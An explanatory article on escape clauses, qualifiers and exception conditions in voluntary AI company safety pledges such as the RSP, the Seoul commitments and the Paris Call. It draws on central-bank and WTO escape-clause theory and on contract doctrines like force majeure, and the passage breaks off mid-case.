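# Escape clauses and exception conditions in voluntary AI safety pledges

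## What counts as an exception in an AI safety pledge?

Voluntary AI safety pledges are public promises about safety that AI companies have no legal duty to make. A company may promise to test its models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, let outsiders examine them, or stop work on a model it cannot make safe. Many of these promises have exceptions, also called escape clauses, which release the company from all or part of the pledge under stated conditions. An exception can make a promise workable, because a company may decline to make an absolute promise if it foresees circumstances in which it would not keep it. But an exception can also leave the company free to do whatever it would have done without the pledge.

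AI safety pledges come in several forms. In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter for its work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. That September Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which it has described as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. In May 2024 the UK government announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The first signatories were sixteen companies, including Google, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai.

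Governments and companies together signed the newest pledge, the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories, while the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, lists nine of each. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta.

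The Seoul signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks, which are company policies that link dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, covers twelve of these frameworks. They include Anthropic's RSP, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the frameworks of Microsoft, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA.

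### How an if-then promise works

The basic unit of a safety framework is a conditional promise. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea in 2023, explained how it works in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the company will delay release or development until they are.

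Karnofsky's worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the capability threshold if it can coach a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, with a substantial chance of success. His notes roughly define this person as having a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months, and say "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent. The company may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights (the learned numbers that make it work). A company that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. Karnofsky thought that in practice this probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear, before the model reaches the threshold.

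Nobody can test for the threshold directly, since the ideal test would have novices release real weapons. Companies mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it would be one. Companies can therefore leave a safety margin. Anthropic's 2023 policy provided for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better methods. It aimed for a sixfold safety buffer so that training could continue during the tests.

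The early frameworks differed in how firmly they tied a missing safeguard to a pause. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing whenever its ability to scale up models outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Under OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, which had four risk levels, OpenAI could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards and develop further only those at "high" or below. Under Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, the company would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols" to keep dangerous models from going without safeguards, so it could keep its promise without pausing.

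### The condition that starts a duty and the exception that ends it

Every if-then promise has a condition, which is easy to mistake for an exception. If a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, the pledge does not require the weapons safeguards, and a company that releases the model without them has kept its word. An exception applies only after the condition has been met. Suppose the model has crossed the threshold and the safeguards are not ready, so the company must pause. If the pledge allows the company to continue because a careless rival is about to overtake it, that permission is the exception, and the rival's progress is its trigger.

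An exception to a pledge is logically interchangeable with an added condition. "Pause if the model is dangerous, unless a careless rival is ahead" and "pause if the model is dangerous and no careless rival is ahead" require a pause in exactly the same cases, but they differ in what outsiders see. A company that invokes the exception concedes that its model is dangerous and that a pause was due, and then has to point to what triggered the exception. If the same term is part of the condition, no pause is due when a careless rival is ahead, so the company has nothing to announce.

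The best-known competitor clause in any AI pledge is a condition that triggers a duty. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A rival's success therefore creates a duty of restraint, rather than ending one as it does under most competitor exceptions. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. The Charter does not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", or say who would judge whether a project meets either description. OpenAI could therefore keep competing without invoking an exception if it found the leading rival insufficiently careful.

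### What can trigger an exception

Emergencies, the most familiar reason for an exception in ordinary life, are the rarest in these texts. Neither the Seoul commitments nor the Paris Call has an emergency clause. The closest is sample wording by METR that Karnofsky reproduced in his notes to the Carnegie Endowment essay. It would let a company continue developing a dangerous model if others were doing the same and nothing else had worked, with the statement that the company "would consider this a dire situation". The clause covers only an emergency created by other developers' actions, so it would not allow a company to deploy an unready model to stop a cyberattack in progress.

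A competitor's conduct can also trigger an exception, even without an emergency. Karnofsky's one-sentence clause lets a company stop adhering to its commitments when an actor not covered by them "is close to building more capable models than ours". OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks have both included terms that depend on what competitors do, but the terms differ in which obligations they release the company from.

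A company may also claim an exemption from its pledge because its model adds little to the danger that already exists. This argument from marginal risk depends on what the model is compared with. Google DeepMind's 2024 threshold for biological weapons covered models that significantly help a non-expert to cause severe harm "compared to other means". OpenAI illustrated its approach with an invented test result, in which a model's information had "comparable utility to existing resources" such as textbooks and search engines. In both cases the comparison is part of the threshold, so it affects when the duty starts. It becomes an exception if a company accepts that its model is over the threshold but argues that a rival's product already offers the same help. Rivals' models improve every few months, while textbooks change slowly, so a safeguard that depends on a comparison with rivals can lapse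 even if the company's own model stays the same.

A pledge can end when a new law replaces it. The companies that made the White House commitments of 2023 intended them to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) mentions that these commitments included testing systems for the ability to replicate themselves. The exception depends on the subject of the regulation, not its strictness, so a weak but binding law could end a stronger voluntary promise. In the Paris Call, by contrast, the promise depends on regulation for its content. Signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, so they have nothing to comply with until an authority adopts a standard.

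Confidentiality exceptions let a company withhold information from the public without changing its other duties. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the Seoul text, contains one. The signatories promise public transparency about how they carry out the commitments, except where openness would increase the danger or reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Commercial sensitivity therefore justifies withholding information only if the harm to the company outweighs the public's gain. The company should still share what it withholds with trusted actors such as its home government. This narrows the exception, but the company does the weighing itself, and the duty to share applies only "as appropriate".

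A qualifier is an exception with no separate trigger. One example is "as appropriate", which occurs four times in the Seoul commitments. Companies must assess risks before deploying a model, but they need to assess them before and during training only "as appropriate". They also need to consider the results of outside evaluations only "as appropriate". The central promise has no such qualifier. In the extreme, the signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds.

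The most heavily qualified promise in any of these texts is the Paris Call's promise on outside testing. Developers undertake to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, in the same sentence, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The first phrase ties the duty to the level of risk, but the second could let a company with no outside evaluators argue that having none is its existing practice. Elsewhere in the declaration, all the signatories commit to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" with no qualifier, which a strict reader could cite, but the developers' specific promise is weaker. The declaration also has no deadlines. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

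Even a short qualifier such as "where appropriate" can seriously weaken a pledge, because a company can skip an evaluation just by judging it inappropriate. To use a competitor exception, a company has to make a factual claim about a rival, and outsiders can check whether the rival exists and how capable its models are.

### Where the deliberate escape clause came from

Qualifiers are common in any negotiated text, but the idea that a well-designed safety pledge should include an escape clause came from early work on if-then commitments. People usually trace it to Karnofsky's September 2024 essay, but METR, then called ARC Evals, had published a version a year earlier, with Karnofsky's help on its framing and language.

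If only cautious developers slow down, incautious ones take the lead, and a safety pledge may leave the world less safe. Karnofsky regarded this as a problem for nearly every way of reducing AI risk, because complete enforcement is so hard. For the early, voluntary period, he proposed letting companies reserve the right to stop adhering if a non-adhering actor was close to building more capable models. He did not expect them to need this exception soon, since the developers likely to build the next generation of leading models had mostly shown interest in such commitments. He also did not think voluntary promises would hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run, which he thought would require regulation and probably international coordination.

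METR's version is much more demanding. A company could invoke it only if it believed that other developers' continued scaling posed unacceptably high risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing those risks, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. It would also continue rigorous testing and keep working with governments to limit all developers, including itself, so the clause would release it from little beyond the obligation to pause.

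Karnofsky's sentence has none of this. The rival must be outside the commitments and close to taking the lead, but it does not have to be dangerous, so a careful laboratory with a different policy would qualify. The exception also releases the company from all of its commitments. The sentence is only an illustration, and Karnofsky refers readers to METR's longer wording for the details. Still, the two versions show how much competitor exceptions can vary. METR's requires a company to admit publicly that it is doing something unsafe, while Karnofsky's requires nothing in return for the release.

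### Exits that nobody wrote as exceptions

A company can sometimes avoid a promise without an exception by reading the promise narrowly. In the Paris Call, developers commit to "implement fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". A company could build such a mechanism, never use it, and still claim to have kept its promise, because the sentence does not state when a shutdown must happen. Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets the thresholds at which risk becomes intolerable, with input from governments and others, and then assesses whether its own models have reached them. The promise not to develop or deploy a model sounds absolute, but it is only as strict as the company's interpretation of its own thresholds. Some passages contain no promise at all. For example, the Paris developers only "acknowledge the risk" of safeguards being removed from openly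 released models.

Scope limits exclude some models from a pledge, so developers need no exception for them. The Paris shutdown promise covers only operations within the developer's control, which excludes copies of an open model on other people's computers. The Seoul commitments apply only to "frontier" models, which the signatories defined as highly capable general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read literally, this definition sets a threshold that rises as the most advanced models improve. A model that falls behind them is no longer covered, however dangerous it may be in absolute terms, and a company that is always a few months behind never has a frontier model. The drafters probably wanted to spare small developers, but the definition works much like a competitor exception that no company has to invoke.

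The third way out of a pledge is to amend it. Unlike invoking an exception, which leaves the pledge in place, an amendment changes what the company is committed to from then on. The Seoul signatories reserved this right from the start, stating that their approaches "may evolve in the future" provided that they explain the changes in public updates. Anthropic has rewritten its RSP several times. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by a member of Anthropic who took significant responsibility for the 2026 rewrite, states that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The post also concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic had committed to pausing even if no other developer did, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

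It is less clear whether OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it still stands. In April 2026 its chief executive, Altman (2026), published a new statement, *Our principles*, which omits the promise without giving a reason, though Altman undertakes in it to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". The closest passage says OpenAI expects that it will at times need to collaborate with governments and other AGI efforts on serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took the new document to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Yet the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, with the promise to stop competing intact. By 30 November the company was arguing, in *People must remain in control of the future*, that from a commercial perspective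 "competition drives progress".

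## Why might a pledge with exceptions be more credible than one without?

If no court will enforce a promise, a company will keep it only while breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it. A company that breaks a safety pledge can lose the trust of its customers, employees and regulators, which may be reason enough to run a test it would rather skip. But holding a model back for a month hurts a company little in a quiet year and far more when it is running out of money. A company will therefore break a pledge without exceptions when keeping it would hurt most, and outsiders who expect this have no reason to believe the pledge in those cases.

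A company could avoid the problem by writing down what it would do in every situation, but hardly anyone manages this, because nobody can foresee everything and describing even the foreseeable cases takes time and money. Economists call an agreement with gaps an incomplete contract, and most contracts are incomplete. *The optimal design of trade policy flexibility in the WTO* (Mahlstein and Schropp, 2007) treats the World Trade Organization (WTO) as an incomplete contract among governments, which may regret their promises when an unanticipated event falls into a gap. An exception covers such events in general terms, much as many merger contracts let a buyer withdraw after a "material" change without saying how large the change must be.

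Exceptions written in general terms are easy to abuse, because the company usually knows much more than outsiders about how much its pledge burdens it. If a pledge excuses the company in an emergency, the company can describe an ordinary month as an emergency, and outsiders may be unable to tell. The exception therefore has to be worth using only in an emergency. One way to achieve this is to attach a penalty to using it.

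### The cost of invoking an exception

Suppose a company loses 2 by keeping a pledge in ordinary times and 10 by keeping it in an emergency, in some unit that combines money, delay and reputation. If it breaks the pledge openly, it loses 6 in trust. The pledge has an exception, and the company loses k by invoking it. This loss might come from a public admission, a report to regulators or extra duties, like those in METR's 2023 clause. The company always chooses the option with the smallest loss.

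| Cost of invoking (k) | Ordinary times | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invokes the exception (1, against 2 for complying) | Invokes the exception (1, against 6 for breaking the pledge) |
| 4 | Complies (2, against 4 for invoking) | Invokes the exception (4, against 6 for breaking the pledge) |
| 7 | Complies (2, against 6 for breaking the pledge) | Breaks the pledge (6, against 7 for invoking) |

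At k = 1, the company never complies. At k = 7, it behaves exactly as it would under a pledge without exceptions. The company complies in ordinary times and stays within the terms of its pledge in an emergency only at k = 4.

More generally, k, the cost of using the exception, must be higher than the cost of complying in ordinary times and lower than both the cost of open breach and the cost of complying in an emergency. In this example, k must be between 2 and 6. An exception makes a pledge more credible only if the company would break the rigid version. If open breach cost 12 instead of 6, the company would keep even a rigid pledge in an emergency, because complying would cost only 10. An exception at k = 4 would then release the company from a promise it would otherwise have kept.

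The company goes without its safeguards in the emergency whether k is 4 or 7, but what happens afterwards differs. Suppose one year in ten has an emergency, and a company that openly breaks its pledge never regains enough trust to make complying worthwhile. Under the rigid pledge, the company complies for an average of nine years before the first emergency, and never again. With the exception, it complies in about nine years out of ten for as long as the costs stay the same.

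The exception may also determine whether the company makes a pledge at all. A company that intended to keep a rigid pledge every year would expect to lose an average of 2.8 a year (nine-tenths of 2 plus one-tenth of 10). With an exception at k = 4, the average falls to 2.2. If the trust that a pledge earns is worth 2.5 a year to the company, it will make the pledge only with the exception.

### When outsiders can check the trigger

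So far in this example, outsiders cannot tell whether there is an emergency, so only the loss from invoking the exception, k, deters false claims. Suppose instead that they can verify the trigger, and that a company that makes a false claim loses 6 in trust as well as k. At k = 1, the company would now lose 7 by making a false claim, so it complies in ordinary times and invokes the exception only in emergencies. Verification removes the lower limit on k, but k must still be below 6 or the company will prefer to breach the pledge openly.

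The checks can deter false claims without catching every one. If outsiders expose a false claim with probability q, the company loses k + 6q on average by making one, which must be more than the 2 it loses by complying. So q must be above 1/6 when k = 1, and above 1/3 when invoking the exception carries no loss (k = 0).

Checking is also costly. In 1979 the economist Robert Townsend worked out the best contract for cases where one party knows the facts and the other must pay to discover them. According to the summary of his result in Beshkar and Bond's *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (2017), the best contracts divide possible situations into two groups. In one, the uninformed party pays to learn the facts, and the contract prescribes the efficient action for that situation. In the other, nobody checks, and the informed party does the same thing whatever the facts are. An ordinary loan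 works roughly like this, since the lender examines the borrower's finances closely only if the borrower stops paying.

For a safety pledge, this would mean investigating whether there is an emergency only when the company claims an exception. That would save a lot of work if emergencies are rare, but only if an investigator can examine what triggered the exception. An investigator could easily check a written request from a government during a cyberattack, but would find it almost impossible to check a company's belief that delay would be too damaging. Some exceptions may leave outsiders nothing to verify. For example, some governments have argued that they alone may judge their use of the WTO's security exception.

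### From monetary rules to trade agreements

Much of this theory came from work on central banks. A central bank wants people to expect low inflation. But once employers and workers have agreed wages on that basis, unexpected inflation makes labour cheaper and raises employment, so the bank is tempted to break its promise to keep inflation low. Economists call such a promise time-inconsistent because keeping it is no longer the bank's best choice once people have acted on it. A strict rule would remove the temptation, but it would also stop the bank from responding to a crisis.

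In *Monetary Policy Strategies*, Flood and Isard (1989) considered this choice for a bank that does not know exactly how the economy works or how likely various shocks are. They found that combining "a simple verifiable rule with discretion" is attractive when waiting to learn the right formula for a rare shock would do damage and the temptation to break promises is strong. This reason for exceptions is absent from the worked example, where everyone knows the numbers. A company that cannot predict what a dangerous model will look like in two years may be unable to write a good detailed rule for it, however honest the company is.

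*Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann 1992) models a government that appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but can override this commitment by dismissing the banker at a cost. The size of that cost determines how often the override matters. After a small shock, dismissal isn't worth the cost, so the banker can hold inflation down. After an extreme shock, dismissal would be worth the cost, so the banker gives way to the government to avoid it. The exception can therefore affect policy even when nobody invokes it. A company could copy this arrangement by giving a safety officer a veto that its board could override only at a serious cost to itself.

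Another approach is to limit how far the promisor can go, without asking for reasons. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, studied a central bank that knows more about the economy than the public does. In their model, the best arrangement lets the bank choose any inflation rate up to a ceiling. The stronger the bank's temptation to inflate, the lower the ceiling should be, and if the temptation is strong enough, the bank should have no discretion. Outsiders can check whether the bank kept to the ceiling by observing what it did, without having to judge its excuse.

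*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) develops the version closest to the worked example. Two governments have agreed to keep tariffs low. In each period, domestic firms that want protection put an unpredictable amount of pressure on both governments, and this pressure determines how much a government would gain by raising its tariffs. A government can comply, invoke the exception and accept a penalty k, or cheat. If it cheats, the other government stops cooperating for good.

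Let K be the largest penalty a government would accept to stay in the agreement rather than leave for ever. When the actual penalty, k, is no higher than K, a government complies if its gain from raising tariffs is smaller than k and invokes the exception if the gain is larger. When k is higher than K, it abandons the agreement if the gain exceeds K and complies otherwise. K corresponds to the 6 in the worked example, but here it depends on the value of future cooperation, so it is lower when governments care less about the future.

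Without an exception, the agreement survives only if governments are patient enough to resist the worst temptation that could ever arise. Let δ be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a government puts on the next period relative to the present one. Let B be the largest possible gain from cheating in one period, and let P and N be the average value of a period with and without cooperation. The condition is then

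δ > B / (P − N + B).

Suppose that cooperation is worth 2 more per period than no cooperation. If the largest possible gain from cheating is also 2, δ has to exceed 0.5 for cooperation to last. If a shock could raise that gain to 10, δ has to exceed 0.83, even though the shock is rare. With an exception, governments can keep cooperating however patient they are, as long as they set the penalty no higher than K.

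The penalty is also self-enforcing, because a government that wants to be trusted again pays it voluntarily and visibly. The international institution only has to check the payment and tell the other members. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, the two governments negotiate the penalty in advance and, because they are identical, agree on the level that is best for both. Real governments differ. One that special interests can easily capture would want a small penalty, while one that can resist them would prefer a large one. An AI company that writes its own pledge sets the penalty alone, so the model gives no reason to expect it to choose the right level.

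### How WTO safeguards work

Trade agreements provide the best evidence on these theories because governments have used their exceptions for decades, and using some exceptions requires a government to give up more than using others. According to a VoxEU column, the WTO has no outside enforcer that could fine or imprison a government. If one member breaks its promises, the members it harms have to bring a case and, with permission, retaliate, usually by raising their own tariffs. Trade promises therefore resemble voluntary pledges because both rely on how the other parties respond, although trade promises are legally binding and have a formal dispute procedure.

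A safeguard is a temporary tariff or quota that protects a domestic industry from a surge in imports. Beshkar and Bond recount that a 1942 agreement between the United States and Mexico allowed concessions to be withdrawn after unforeseen developments, and similar language became Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor. To use the exception, a government must investigate and show that increased imports have caused or threaten "serious injury" to the industry. In the United States, according to Rosendorff and Milner, the president may grant protection only after a trade commission has investigated.

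Since 1995 the WTO's Agreement on Safeguards has also set time limits. A safeguard may normally last four years, or eight with an extension, and the government then has to wait before protecting the same product again. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) found that a waiting period as long as the last use of the exception can make the negotiating governments better off. The wait works like a higher k, because a government that uses the exception for a mild problem gives up the chance to use it for a severe one soon afterwards. A pledge could include a similar limit even if nobody could measure or collect a penalty.

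The direct penalty used to be higher. Beshkar (2009) explains that under Article XIX, a government that used a safeguard had to agree on compensation with the exporting countries or accept equivalent retaliation. The 1995 agreement generally rules out retaliation for the first three years if the safeguard follows the rules and imports have risen in absolute terms. Officials wanted to make safeguards more attractive because governments had been turning to ways of protecting their industries that carried lower penalties.

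The record under the old rules fits the theory well. Rosendorff and Milner report that governments invoked Article XIX only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but antidumping clauses more than two thousand times since 1970. Antidumping rules let a government add duties to imports sold at "less than fair value" without owing compensation. Governments also pressed exporting countries to adopt "voluntary export restraints", limits on their own sales that involved no formal penalty and let the exporters charge higher prices. The 1995 agreement banned these restraints.

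Bown (2002), in *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular?*, found their unpopularity puzzling because many of the new rules, including the reduction in compensation, seemed to make safeguards more appealing. Part of the answer is probably that antidumping remained available and still cost less. The worked example has the same weakness if the company has a fourth option. Suppose it can interpret its pledge narrowly at a cost of 3. In an emergency, it will then do that instead of using the exception at k = 4. If a narrow interpretation costs only 1, the company will choose it over complying even in ordinary times. Even a well-chosen k therefore works only if the other ways out of the pledge cost more than the exception.

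Governments have another easy way out when the tariff they charge is below the maximum they have promised not to exceed. Trade economists call this gap overhang, and a government can raise its tariff within it without giving a reason. Beshkar and Bond examined 416,156 product lines, each a type of product in one of 106 WTO members. About 54 percent had overhang and another 22 percent had no maximum at all, while governments had opened safeguard investigations on 0.39 percent and adopted safeguards on 0.16 percent. This slack matters less than its share of product lines would imply, because the lines with no room below the maximum accounted for 65 percent of imports by value, but governments still got their flexibility mostly from loose promises rather than from safeguards.

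Busch and Pelc studied how governments choose between trade remedies, such as safeguards and antidumping duties, and tariff overhang, which is the room to raise a tariff up to its agreed maximum. Trade remedies follow a strict method and are subject to legal review, which shows other countries that the government is departing from free trade only temporarily. Raising a tariff within the overhang requires no such review. Busch and Pelc argue that governments use trade remedies when an import surge is large enough to prove injury. A loosely set capability threshold gives an AI company the same kind of unreviewed freedom, and a company with enough of it will seldom need a written exception. Rare use of an exception is therefore weak evidence that a pledge is strict.

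### Do exceptions lead to stronger promises?

The theory predicts that governments will promise more if they have a way out. *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (Kucik and Reinhardt 2008) tests this on antidumping, which WTO members use far more than safeguards. Members opened more than 2,900 antidumping investigations from 1995 to 2006. A government can use this exception only if it has set up domestic procedures for it, so the study compares countries that had these procedures with countries that did not.

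Simply comparing countries with and without antidumping procedures would be misleading, because a government that already plans to open its markets might set up the procedures in preparation. The study therefore modelled the decisions to adopt the procedures and to join the WTO, and corrected for the influence of one on the other. After this correction, countries with antidumping procedures were significantly more likely to join, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice. The last result matters most for credibility because it concerns what governments did, not only what they promised.

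Pelc (2009) compared individual products and, according to Beshkar and Bond, found less overhang in sectors that had used trade remedies. This fits Beshkar and Bond's model, in which governments can set tariffs freely below a maximum but have to prove their case to exceed it. The easier it is to prove the case, the lower the maximum governments should accept, because they need less slack for bad times. Pelc's result could also have a simpler explanation, which is that a government with no room below its maximum has to use a trade remedy to protect an industry. Kucik and Reinhardt correct for reverse causation, so their study is stronger evidence that exceptions support commitment.

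Baccini and colleagues found a similar link between depth and flexibility in a large study of preferential trade agreements, which are made between particular countries or groups of countries. None of these studies shows that an exception needs to be burdensome to use. Kucik and Reinhardt found their effect for an exception that is less burdensome than safeguards, although a government must still investigate and show injury before using it. There is good evidence that exceptions help governments make and keep stronger promises, but much less evidence on how burdensome the exceptions should be.

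### Do exceptions invite overuse?

One objection is that a company with an exception will use it too often. The usual reply is that invoking an exception is burdensome enough to prevent this. Safeguards were rare under the old trade rules, and investigations also helped limit their use. Rosendorff and Milner count 92 safeguard cases in the United States between 1975 and 1990, of which only 13 led to relief for the industry and seven more led to assistance in adjusting to imports. Bown and Crowley (2013) tested the theory that a government in a self-enforcing agreement should raise tariffs during import surges, when it is most tempted to abandon the agreement. They found that American use of antidumping duties and safeguards was broadly consistent with this theory across 283 industries and 49 trading partners from 1997 to 2006.

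This reply assumes that emergencies arise independently of the exception. *The Political Economy of WTO Exceptions* (2022) challenges the "safety valve" view of exceptions on this point. Trade policy results from bargaining between interest groups, and exceptions change which groups form alliances. An industry that wants protection will often ally itself with environmental or public health groups if the treaty makes an exception for their goals. Something similar could happen inside an AI company. If its pledge has an exception for national security, staff who want an early release have a reason to look for a government customer. The exception would then create some of the cases it was supposed to excuse, and a deterrent against using it that seemed strong enough when the company made the pledge might turn out to be too weak.

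*Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld, 1991) describes a deeper problem, which remains even if the cost is set correctly. In its model, a government has fixed its exchange rate and can devalue at a political cost. If workers expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages to protect their purchasing power. At the fixed rate, the higher wages cause unemployment, which leads the government to devalue in response to shocks it would otherwise have tolerated, as the workers expected. If workers had expected the government to keep the rate fixed, the same political cost would have been enough to make it do so.

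In one of Obstfeld's numerical examples, the same cost of devaluing can lead to two outcomes. In the better one, the government devalues with a probability of 13.5 percent in each period, and his measure of social loss is 1.90, compared with 2.16 for an exchange rate that can never change. In the worse one, the probability is 44.6 percent and the loss is 2.65, so the country would be better off without the exception. Another example has three possible outcomes, the worst of which is almost as bad as having no rule at all. But when the government has only a small incentive to devalue by surprise and is fairly reluctant to accommodate higher wages, he finds a single outcome, and the exception is an improvement.

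A safety pledge could fail in the same way, because the cost of 6 for open breach is a loss of public trust. If the public already expects the company to claim an emergency whenever one is convenient, the company has little trust left to lose. Suppose this suspicion reduces the cost of breach from 6 to 1.5. Complying costs 2 even in ordinary times, so the company now always breaks the pledge, which confirms the public's suspicion. Obstfeld concluded that the right cost is necessary but not sufficient, and that an irrevocable rule may be better where the bad outcome is a serious risk. Another remedy is to let outsiders check whether there is an emergency, so that they do not have to guess how the company will behave. These checks work best if the company sets them up before it first needs the exception, while it still has trust to lose.

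Arms control offers a reason to be careful about applying the trade evidence to dangerous technology. Rosendorff and Milner note that most of the American-Soviet agreements on strategic arms, along with the treaties on missile defence and intermediate-range missiles, had no clause for temporary suspension, although some allowed withdrawal after notice. They suggest this is because leaders face fewer sudden domestic pressures over weapons than over trade. Another possible reason is that even a short lapse in arms control may do harm that a government cannot undo, whereas it can compensate for a few years of higher tariffs.

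The worked example counts only the company's losses. If releasing an unsafe model in an emergency would cause the public a loss of 100, an exception at k = 4 is credible but still a bad idea. Raising the company's loss from an open breach above 10 would protect the public better, because the company would then keep the rigid pledge even in the emergency.

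## When do courts excuse a promise because of an outside event?

Courts rarely release a party from a contract because an outside event made its promise harder to keep. The parties can agree on a wider excuse in advance, but a judge may then have to decide whether it covers the event and whether the event stopped the party from performing. These rulings do not bind an AI company whose pledge is not a contract, but anyone can apply the same tests to the pledge, and judges have used them for generations to check claimed exceptions against evidence.

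### What the law excuses without a clause

The New York Court of Appeals explained in *Kel Kim Corp. v. Central Markets, Inc.* (1987) that a party must generally keep its promise or pay damages, even if unforeseen circumstances make doing so burdensome. Until the late nineteenth century, even impossibility was not usually a defence. Courts have kept such defences narrow partly because contracts exist to settle who bears which risks.

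Under the modern doctrine of impossibility, courts excuse a party from its promise if an event destroys the subject matter of the contract or the means of performing it. The party must also have been unable to foresee the event or guard against it in the contract. The looser doctrine of impracticability covers cases where performance is still physically possible, but so different from what the parties expected that the contract cannot reasonably be thought to govern it.

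Frustration of purpose applies when a party can still perform but doing so no longer serves its purpose. Mayer Brown's *Considering Contractual Force Majeure Provisions Alongside New York Common Law Doctrines* (2026) gives the example of a restaurant lease whose purpose was frustrated because construction of a public sewer kept the tenant from opening for three years. Losing business during the COVID-19 pandemic did not qualify, because temporary hardship is not enough.

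English courts are also reluctant to find frustration. Crowell & Moring's *Supply Chain Disruption* cites the *Tsakiroglou* case, in which the closure of the Suez Canal did not frustrate a contract because the goods could still travel by another route. According to Building Law Monthly's *Fire safety defects did not frustrate a lease*, the High Court held in 2026 that neither alleged cladding defects nor the laws passed after the Grenfell Tower fire had frustrated a 25-year lease of buildings for educational use. The defence is especially hard to use when the event affects only part of a long contract's life. Most safety pledges have no end date, so a company would have the same difficulty if it relied on a rival's lead that might last six months.

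### What a force majeure clause adds

Parties who want more protection than these doctrines offer can write a force majeure clause, which excuses performance when a listed event outside a party's control prevents it. Rothstein (2022) notes that courts apply the doctrines even more narrowly than a typical force majeure clause. In *Point Energy Partners Permian, LLC v. MRC Permian Company*, the Supreme Court of Texas said that force majeure clauses in oil and gas leases differ mainly in how they define the event, how closely they tie it to the failure to perform, what the party must do to overcome the event, when the party must give notice, and how long the excuse lasts.

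Kel Kim, the company in the New York case, ran a roller skating rink in a former supermarket. Its lease required liability insurance of $1 million per accident. After six years its insurer declined to renew the policy, and Kel Kim said that no other insurer would provide enough cover. The force majeure clause listed events such as labour disputes, riots, war and bad weather, followed by "other similar causes beyond the control of such party". The New York Court of Appeals ruled against Kel Kim, holding that a clause ordinarily covers an event only if it names that event, and that general words at the end of a list cover only things of the same kind. The listed events would interrupt the rink's daily operations, whereas the insurance requirement protected the landlord.

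In *JN Contemporary Art LLC v. Phillips Auctioneers LLC* (2022), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court applying New York law, found that a pandemic met the same test. The auction house Phillips had guaranteed JN, an art dealer, at least $5 million for a painting to be auctioned in May 2020. New York's governor then banned most in-person business, and Phillips terminated the agreement. The agreement had a clause covering postponement for "circumstances beyond our or your reasonable control", with examples such as natural disaster, war and terrorist attack. The judges found it enough that the pandemic and the shutdown orders resembled these events, which all disrupt society on a large scale without either party being at fault. They did not decide whether a pandemic is a natural disaster.

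JN also argued that Phillips had chosen to postpone the auction, because it announced the decision two days before the governor restricted gatherings. The court answered that the pandemic had forced the decision and that the auction would soon have been illegal anyway. A party must therefore show that the event was outside its control, but this alone is not enough, since Kel Kim had no control over the insurance market and was still not excused.

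### Could the party have foreseen the event?

The Texas Court of Appeals decided *TEC Olmos, LLC v. ConocoPhillips Co.* (2018) on the basis of foreseeability. Olmos had promised to start drilling a test well on land leased by ConocoPhillips before a deadline, or pay $500,000. The price of oil fell sharply, Olmos's financier withdrew, and Olmos could not find another. The contract's force majeure clause listed fire, flood, war and similar events, followed by any other cause beyond a party's reasonable control.

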